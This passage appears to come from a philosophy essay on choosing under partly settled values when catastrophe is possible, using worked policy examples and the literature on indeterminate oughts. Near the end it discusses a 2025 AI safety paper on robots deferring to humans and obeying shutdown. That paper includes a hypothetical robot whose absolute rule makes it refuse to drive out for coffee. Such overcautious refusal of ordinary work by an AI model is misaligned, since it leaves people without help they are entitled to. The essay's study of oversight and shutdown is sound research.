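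Rheinberger and Treich reviewed about twenty such results to see whether people especially dislike large accidents when the expected number of deaths is the same. They found more evidence against this than for it. In a study of the London Underground, 67 percent of people thought 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, and 20 percent thought the single accident was worse. People asked about nuclear power, by contrast, concentrated on how many would die in an accident and paid little attention to how unlikely it was.

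One explanation for the first pattern is that people become less sensitive to each further death as the total rises. In Rheinberger's own study of road accidents, people answered as if the badness of an accident were the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84. On that scale, an accident that killed six people would be about 4.5 times as bad as one that killed one person. Most of the studies in the review involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, so they are a poor guide to how people would compare millions of deaths with billions.

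## Whether partly settled values can rule out catastrophic outcomes

A committee member who can't decide between patients A and B may still be sure that she doesn't want everyone to die. The surveys on extinction suggest that many people rank catastrophe last fairly reliably, even if they have no firm view of how much worse it is. If that ranking is part of their values, it may rule out some choices, even though it leaves many other questions open.

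### The argument from unanimity

The argument has four steps:

1. A person's values leave some comparisons open, so they have many admissible completions, meaning full rankings that fit everything she has settled.
2. However she fills in the open comparisons, a catastrophe ranks below some alternative she could choose.
3. By the unanimity rule, that alternative is determinately better than the catastrophe.
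4. She shouldn't choose an outcome when a determinately better one is available.

So she shouldn't choose the catastrophe.

In the earlier example, A scored 90 for waiting and 40 for benefit, B scored 50 and 85, and the committee member's values gave waiting a weight somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose these are the scores of two policies for sharing out kidneys. A third policy, K, leads to a catastrophe that leaves nobody to treat, so it scores 0 on both counts. K's total is 0 at every weight, while within her range A's total is at least 55 and B's is at least 60.5, so she can reject K without deciding between A and B.

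She doesn't need to know the exact limits of her range either. Even if waiting could have any weight from 0 to 1, A would still score at least 40 and B at least 50.

Williams defends the reasoning behind the last step in a draft paper, *Classicism and Indeterminacy* (2011). If an act is best on every sharpening of a person's values, it is definitely right. If it is not best on any sharpening, it is definitely wrong, even when the sharpenings disagree about which act is best. Here some sharpenings favour A and others favour B, but none favours K.

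Most of the weight therefore rests on the second step. It is a claim about a particular person's values, and logic can't establish it.

### When the catastrophe is only a risk

Options that offer some benefit and a small chance of disaster are much more common than choices between a good policy and certain disaster. Suppose A is completely safe, and a new policy has a probability p of causing K but otherwise scores 100 for waiting and 60 for benefit, which is better than A on both counts.

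Each completion gives this gamble an expected score. If K scores 0, that score is higher than A whenever p is below (G − A)/G, where G is the new policy's total without a catastrophe and A is the safe policy's total.

| Weight on waiting | Safe policy A | New policy without catastrophe | Gamble is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55 | 72 | 23.6% |
| 0.5 | 65 | 80 | 18.8% |
| 0.7 | 75 | 88 | 14.8% |

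The gamble is determinately worse than A if the chance of catastrophe is above 23.6 percent, and determinately better if it is below 14.8 percent. Between those figures, her values don't settle the choice.

These limits are high because they score the catastrophe at 0, which means only that the policy does no good. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also destroy much else that she cares about, so its value could be far below 0. Suppose her values don't settle where it falls between 0 and −1,000. If K is worth −c, the gamble is better when p is below (G − A)/(G + c). With a weight of 0.7 and K at −1,000, this limit is 13/1,088, or about 1.2 percent. With a weight of 0.3 and K at 0, it is 23.6 percent.

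The open range now runs from about 1.2 to 23.6 percent, so at a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, her values don't settle whether to take the gamble, even though K is the worst outcome on every completion. Her ranking is just as firm as before, but the argument is weaker because she hasn't settled how bad K is.

She could make the argument much stronger without finding an exact value for K. If she were sure it was −500 or less, the top of the open range would fall from 23.6 to 3.0 percent.

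The ranking alone does settle one kind of choice under risk. If two policies have the same benefits and one has a lower chance of K, that one is determinately better. She should therefore accept any reduction in the risk that sacrifices no benefits. She needs some idea of how bad K is only when reducing the risk means giving up some benefit.

### Rules for open cases

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. With a weight of 0.5, A scores 65, while the gamble scores 72 if K is worth 0 and −28 if K is worth −1,000. The unanimity rule therefore doesn't rank the two options, and she needs another way to choose.

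A permissive rule allows any option that isn't determinately worse than another. A stricter rule allows only options that are best on at least one completion. The two rules agree when there are only two options, but with more they can disagree about compromises. Suppose policy E scores 68 for waiting and 60 for benefit.

| Policy | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 0.5 | Total at weight 0.7 |
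|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 65 | 75 |
| B | 74.5 | 67.5 | 60.5 |
| E | 62.4 | 64 | 65.6 |

E beats A at one end of the range and B at the other, so it isn't determinately worse than either. But at every weight, at least one of A and B scores more than 66, so E is never the best. The permissive rule allows E and the stricter rule forbids it.

A more cautious person might choose the option with the highest minimum score, or accept a risk of catastrophe only when the gamble is determinately better. She could also average each option's scores over all her completions. If K can be anywhere between 0 and −1,000, these rules allow very different levels of risk.

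| Rule | Highest chance of catastrophe she may accept |
|---|---|
| Allow anything that isn't determinately worse | 23.6% |
| Require an option to be best on some completion | 23.6% |
| Choose the highest average score | 2.6% |
| Choose the option with the highest lowest score | 1.6% |
| Gamble only if it is determinately better | 1.2% |

The average here counts every weight and every value of K in her ranges equally.

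The limits differ by a factor of about twenty, although the person's values are the same in every row. Each rule also has a drawback. The permissive rule would let her accept a one in five chance of disaster. The cautious rules depend almost entirely on her most extreme completion, so if she also allowed that K might be worth −10,000, the 1.6 percent limit would fall to 0.17 percent. Averaging is also sensitive to this change, which would cut its limit from 2.6 to 0.3 percent. It also requires a common scale for all the completions and a reason to count them equally, and her values may not provide either.

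### Williams on indeterminate oughts

The main example in *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) is a drunken promise. A man says something to Mary about voting for her as party president, and later learns that Fred's policies are much better. He remembers exactly what he said, but his words were ambiguous and he was fairly drunk, so there is no fact about whether he promised. If people ought to keep their promises, it is indeterminate whether he ought to vote for Mary.

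Unsettled values differ from ordinary uncertainty. Someone who is uncertain can look for evidence or hope for a particular answer, but neither makes much sense for someone who knows that no fact is missing. Williams considers theories that would let us treat the two alike, which would be convenient, but those theories have to explain away this important difference.

Williams proposes that an act is permissible if it isn't determinately impermissible, so the voter may choose either candidate. Anyone who blames him for voting for Fred has to assume that he promised, but there is no answer to whether he did. A critic who takes no side on unsettled questions therefore has no grounds for blaming him.

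This is more demanding than tossing a coin between equally good options. Williams thinks the voter has to decide whether words like his count as a promise, and then treat similar words the same way in future. His judgement has no deeper basis, and he could as easily have gone the other way. Williams thinks this explains why such decisions make people uneasy, especially when the stakes are high.

It also gives people a reason to avoid open cases when they can. Suppose someone has promised to bring a blue object and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork. It is indeterminate whether bringing the fork would keep the promise, so bringing it isn't determinately wrong. But the spoon is obviously the better choice. According to Williams, this is because only the spoon is a reliable way to do the right thing.

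The same reasoning doesn't favour the safe policy A over the gamble when the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, because A isn't like the spoon. If K is worth 0, the gamble is better, so choosing A is a mistake on some completions. A would be like the spoon if the committee member's values also included a firm permission to refuse any serious risk of catastrophe. Many people may well accept such a permission, but the extinction surveys didn't include a question about it.

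Williams also considers a view on which claims can be true to a degree, so a person should choose the act that is permissible to the highest degree. If we measure that degree by the share of completions on which an act is best, again counting them equally, A scores 93 percent when the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. This result seems sensible, but the method ignores how much is at stake on each completion. Suppose the weight is fixed at 0.5, and 60 percent of her completions put K at 0 while 40 percent put it at −1,000. Under this rule, she should gamble, although she would gain 7 points on the first group of completions and lose 93 on the second.

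### Whether to hedge

In his draft, Williams uses a well-known case about miners to illustrate how little room his approach leaves for compromise. Ten miners are together in one of two shafts, and a flood is coming. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, but blocking the other one drowns them all. If neither is blocked, one miner dies. A rescuer who doesn't know which shaft they are in should block neither, even though that is not the best act in either case.

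Williams argues that when a person's values are indeterminate, an act is definitely wrong if it isn't best on any sharpening, meaning any way of making those values fully precise. This is troubling when one of the sharpenings involves a catastrophe. Suppose a person's values have only two sharpenings and she must choose among three policies. Policy X is worth 100 on one sharpening and −1,000 on the other, policy Y is the reverse, and policy Z is worth 90 on both. Z seems much wiser, but it isn't best on either sharpening, so under Williams's principle she has to choose a policy that is catastrophic on one of them.

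The problem is less serious if her values also allow positions between the two views. On a completion that gives the views equal weight, X and Y are each worth −450, and Z is easily the best. So the principle forbids Z only if she is torn between the two views and her values allow no position between them.

Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, gives a counterexample to a rule he attributes to Williams, that if no option is permissible on every sharpening, a person may choose any option that is permissible on at least one. Alice is about to enter a machine, and it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out will be her. She can arrange for that person to receive $20,000, to receive $1, or to watch her brother receive $100,000. Alice cares about her own money and not about a stranger's. She wants her brother to have money only if she is there to see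 it, and otherwise would rather he had none.

If the person who comes out is Alice, the gift to her brother is best and the $1 is worst. If it is someone else, the $20,000 and the $1 tie for best, because the money goes to a stranger. The $1 is among the best options on the second sharpening, so the rule allows it, even though it is never better than the $20,000 and may be far worse. Bales concludes that a person should never choose an option if another is at least as good on every sharpening and better on at least one.

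This correction could matter for catastrophes. Someone may be unsure whether the loss of humanity's future matters beyond the deaths. On the completion where it doesn't matter, two policies that differ only in how they affect that future will tie. Without the correction, the rule could allow her to choose the more dangerous policy.

Bales also objects that the permissive rule allows poor hedges. In one example, Bertha, who cares only about herself, will enter the same machine in a week. She can take $100 now, have $1,000 go to whoever comes out, or split the money, with $50.01 for her now and $50.01 for whoever comes out. Compared with taking the $100, splitting gains her two cents if she is the person who comes out and loses her nearly $50 if she isn't. The permissive rule allows splitting because it is better than the $100 on the sharpening where she is that person, and better than the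 $1,000 on the sharpening where she isn't.

He rejects all but two rules. One is the stricter rule with his correction, and the other adds up an option's value over all the sharpenings. The first would allow the committee member to take a gamble with a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, but the second would not, at least if she weighted her sharpenings equally.

### Whether unanimity works for gambles

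All these percentages depend on the assumption that a person should judge a gamble by its expected score on each completion. The compromise policy E illustrates a consequence of this assumption that some philosophers reject.

Suppose the committee can adopt E or toss a coin between A and B. At a weight of 0.3, the coin toss has an expected score of 64.75 and E scores 62.4. At 0.7, the coin toss has an expected score of 67.75 and E scores 65.6. The coin toss also scores higher at every weight in between, so by the unanimity rule it is determinately better than adopting E. But whichever way the coin lands, the committee ends up with a policy that isn't determinately better than E.

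This breaks a principle called negative dominance, which says that one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. In *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) combine negative dominance with a weak principle about fairness to individuals, which says that if one lottery gives some people unambiguously better prospects than another, and everyone else equally good ones, it is the better lottery. They show that these two principles, together with a few modest assumptions, rule out many kinds of incompleteness in what is good for people or good overall.

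In separate work, Lederman shows that negative dominance also conflicts with the independence axiom of expected utility theory when preferences are incomplete. Independence is roughly the principle that a preference between two lotteries shouldn't change when we mix each of them with the same third lottery. He develops a consistent theory that allows incomplete preferences but gives up independence.

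Both results are compatible with rejecting K. If Tarsney and colleagues are right and the ranking has no gaps, K can still rank last. Preferring A to a very risky gamble also satisfies negative dominance, because A is determinately better than K, which is one of the gamble's possible outcomes. The exact limits on acceptable risk could change, however, because they come from expected scores.

Another dispute lends the expected-score method some support. Suppose a coin toss puts A in one of two sealed envelopes and B in the other, and someone then slightly improves whatever is in the left envelope. The left envelope now offers the same chances as the right, but of slightly better outcomes. However the coin landed, though, its contents won't be determinately better than the right envelope's. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson argue that a rational person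 has to prefer the better chances in cases like this. The expected-score method also favors the left envelope.

### A chain of permissible steps

A series of choices can have a determinately bad result even if no single choice in it is determinately bad. Suppose the committee starts with policy A and each year compares a new policy only with the current one.

| Year | Waiting | Benefit | Total at weight 0.3 | Total at weight 0.7 |
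|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 40 | 55 | 75 |
| 1 | 38 | 64 | 56.2 | 45.8 |
| 2 | 56 | 25 | 34.3 | 46.7 |
| 3 | 23 | 40 | 34.9 | 28.1 |
| 4 | 35 | 15 | 21 | 29 |

Each new policy is better than the previous one at one end of the range, so no move is determinately wrong. But after four years the committee has a policy far worse than A at every weight. Twenty moves at this rate would reduce its scores to less than 1 percent of the original. The committee could get very close to K in permissible steps, even though a direct move to K would always have been forbidden.

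The committee can easily avoid this if A is still available. In the second year, the new policy scores 56 and 25, which is determinately worse than A's 90 and 40, so the unanimity rule would forbid it. The chain is dangerous only when each move makes the earlier options unavailable.

A committee that could foresee the sequence would also have reason not to start it. Williams points out that standard decision theory, applied to the whole sequence, implies that people determinately ought not to go through with it.

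If the committee can neither go back nor look ahead, it could still treat its earlier choices as binding. *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) proposes that rational people resolve open cases arbitrarily but have to respect those decisions later. The committee's first move is an improvement only if the weight on waiting is below about 0.32, and its second only if the weight is above about 0.68. If it acts on a low weight in the first year, it can't consistently act on a high one in the second.

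Sarah Moss objects to Williams's theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* (2015). She argues that no requirements of rationality are essentially historical, so someone's choice last year can't by itself make a different choice irrational now.

The committee could still decide to publish its weights in advance because it wants to avoid the chain, and it would already have that reason at the time. This is probably the best practical reply, but it needs someone to keep track, so it helps much less when different organisations take the successive steps and none compares the latest position with the first.

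### When every option carries some risk

A rule against ever risking catastrophe would forbid almost everything. In their 2025 paper on AI safety, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon give the example of a robot that treats "do not kill" as an absolute rule. It might refuse to drive out for coffee because driving always carries some chance of killing someone, even though staying at home isn't perfectly safe either.

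The unanimity argument doesn't need such a rule, because it compares the risks of the available options. Suppose policy A also has a 1 percent chance of ending in K. With K anywhere between 0 and −1,000, the open range for the new policy moves from 1.2–23.6 percent to 2.2–24.4 percent. At the bottom of the range, she can accept about 1.2 percentage points more risk than A has, almost the same as before.

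If every option has exactly the same chance of K, that chance gives her no reason to prefer one to another, and she can choose on other grounds. This reply works only if she can estimate the risks. When experts disagree about whether a danger is 1 percent or 20 percent, the open range will be wider still, partly because the facts are disputed and partly because her values are not fully settled.

### Which completions count

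Under the unanimity rule, a single admissible completion can block a conclusion, so the results depend heavily on who decides which completions are admissible. Someone who wanted a particular conclusion could get it by excluding the completions that conflict with it.

Some ethical views don't count extinction as bad in itself, and others welcome it. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, thinks it would be better if humanity died out, though he wants this to happen because people stop having children, not because anyone kills them. A small minority of respondents in the extinction surveys also said extinction would be good.

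A completion of one person's values is admissible only if it agrees with everything she has settled, so a view she firmly rejects isn't an admissible completion, however well a philosopher defends it. By the same standard, the argument gives someone who really does welcome extinction no reason to avoid it.

She may also be undecided about humanity's future and still reject extinction. In the earlier example, the badness of extinction was 100 for the deaths plus F for the loss of humanity's future, so extinction is worse than no catastrophe as long as F is above −100. Suppose her values allow F to be anything from −50 to 500. Extinction is still determinately worse than no catastrophe, but it is no longer determinately the worst outcome, because a catastrophe that killed 80 percent of people would be worse if F were below −20.

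Partly settled values can rule out a catastrophe only if it is described in enough detail. People who disagree about the value of future people would nearly all condemn a disaster that kills billions, but they would disagree about a painless extinction that happened because no one had children.

Views that agree about ordinary cases can also disagree about extreme ones. In AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (x-risk is short for existential risk), a utilitarian and a Christian both work to reduce poverty today. Given far more power, the utilitarian might replace humans with efficient systems for producing pleasure, while the Christian might devote most resources to glorifying God. Each could see the other's future as a terrible loss. Both would presumably reject a dead planet, but they might disagree about whether a world without humans would be a catastrophe.

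AI Impacts adds that people might agree much more after long reflection. Until they do, a group that gives every member's completions a veto can probably rule out little. It could use a majority vote instead, but it would then need to argue that voting is fair, in addition to making the argument from unanimity.

### Treating catastrophe as infinitely bad

Someone might try to remove the open range by treating K as infinitely bad. The gamble would then be worse than A if it carried any chance of catastrophe, however large the benefit. And if every option carried some risk of catastrophe, all their expected scores would be minus infinity, so she couldn't compare them.

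Benavoli and colleagues face the same difficulty when they try to ensure that a robot always obeys an instruction to shut down. No finite bonus for obedience is large enough to outweigh an unlimited number of useful tasks, but an infinite bonus makes the robot unable to compare one task with another. They solve this with a lexical ordering, in which the robot compares its options on obedience first and considers the tasks only if the options tie.

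A lexical ordering restores the comparisons, but if the committee member applied it to catastrophe, tiny differences in probability would still dominate. A policy that lowered the chance of K by one in a trillion would beat any other, even if it were far worse in every other respect. Benavoli and colleagues think a lexical ordering suits shutdown because the instruction is clear and engineers can plan for its consequences, much as a pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. They expect strict priorities to be much harder to apply where rules are vague and outcomes uncertain.

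The unanimity argument requires K to rank last on every completion, and K can do that with a finite value. Small risks still matter a lot if that value is very negative. If K might be worth −1 million, the bottom of the open range falls to about 0.0013 percent, or roughly 1 in 80,000. But not every larger risk is determinately wrong, because the top of the range stays at 23.6 percent as long as the committee member's values also allow K to be worth 0.

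So an extremely bad completion makes more choices open, and whether she may take the gamble then depends on her rule for open cases. The cautious rules come close to banning it, and so does averaging, which would limit the risk to about 0.003 percent. A person who doesn't want tiny probabilities to control her decisions could limit how bad K might be, or use a rule that allows the gamble whenever some completion favours it. Some people will accept the result because they think even a very small chance of losing everything deserves a great deal of attention.

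### What the 2025 results prove about AI systems

Benavoli and colleagues argue more generally that AI systems should represent human preferences as uncertain and incomplete. In their model, a robot can carry out a plan at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who may approve the plan or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to satisfy the human's preferences, which it has to learn from her choices.

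They first assume that the human has a complete ranking. Deferring to her is then always optimal if she never makes mistakes and the robot is uncertain about her preferences, but never optimal if she sometimes makes mistakes and the robot is certain about her preferences.

For example, suppose the human judges a plan wrongly 10 percent of the time, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, acting has an expected value of 10 and deferring has an expected value of 9. If the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, acting has an expected value of 0, but deferring has an expected value of 4 because the human will usually approve a good plan and stop a bad one.

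Incomplete preferences complicate this, because a rational person forced to choose between incomparable options looks as if she makes mistakes. A robot with no uncertainty would then never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if she can instead report that the options are incomparable, deferring to her is never dominated, meaning that no other action is better by all of her competing standards. This is weaker than showing that deferring is best.

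These theorems give developers a good reason not to treat forced choices as a complete ranking. But they are about when a robot leaves a decision to a person, and they don't show that the person's decision will avoid catastrophe. They also don't apply to a robot with any goal besides satisfying that person's preferences.

The model also assumes a cautious rule, under which the human keeps the status quo unless she finds the plan better, even if the two are incomparable. This default is safe for someone who already has policy A, but it offers much less protection if the status quo is the more dangerous option.
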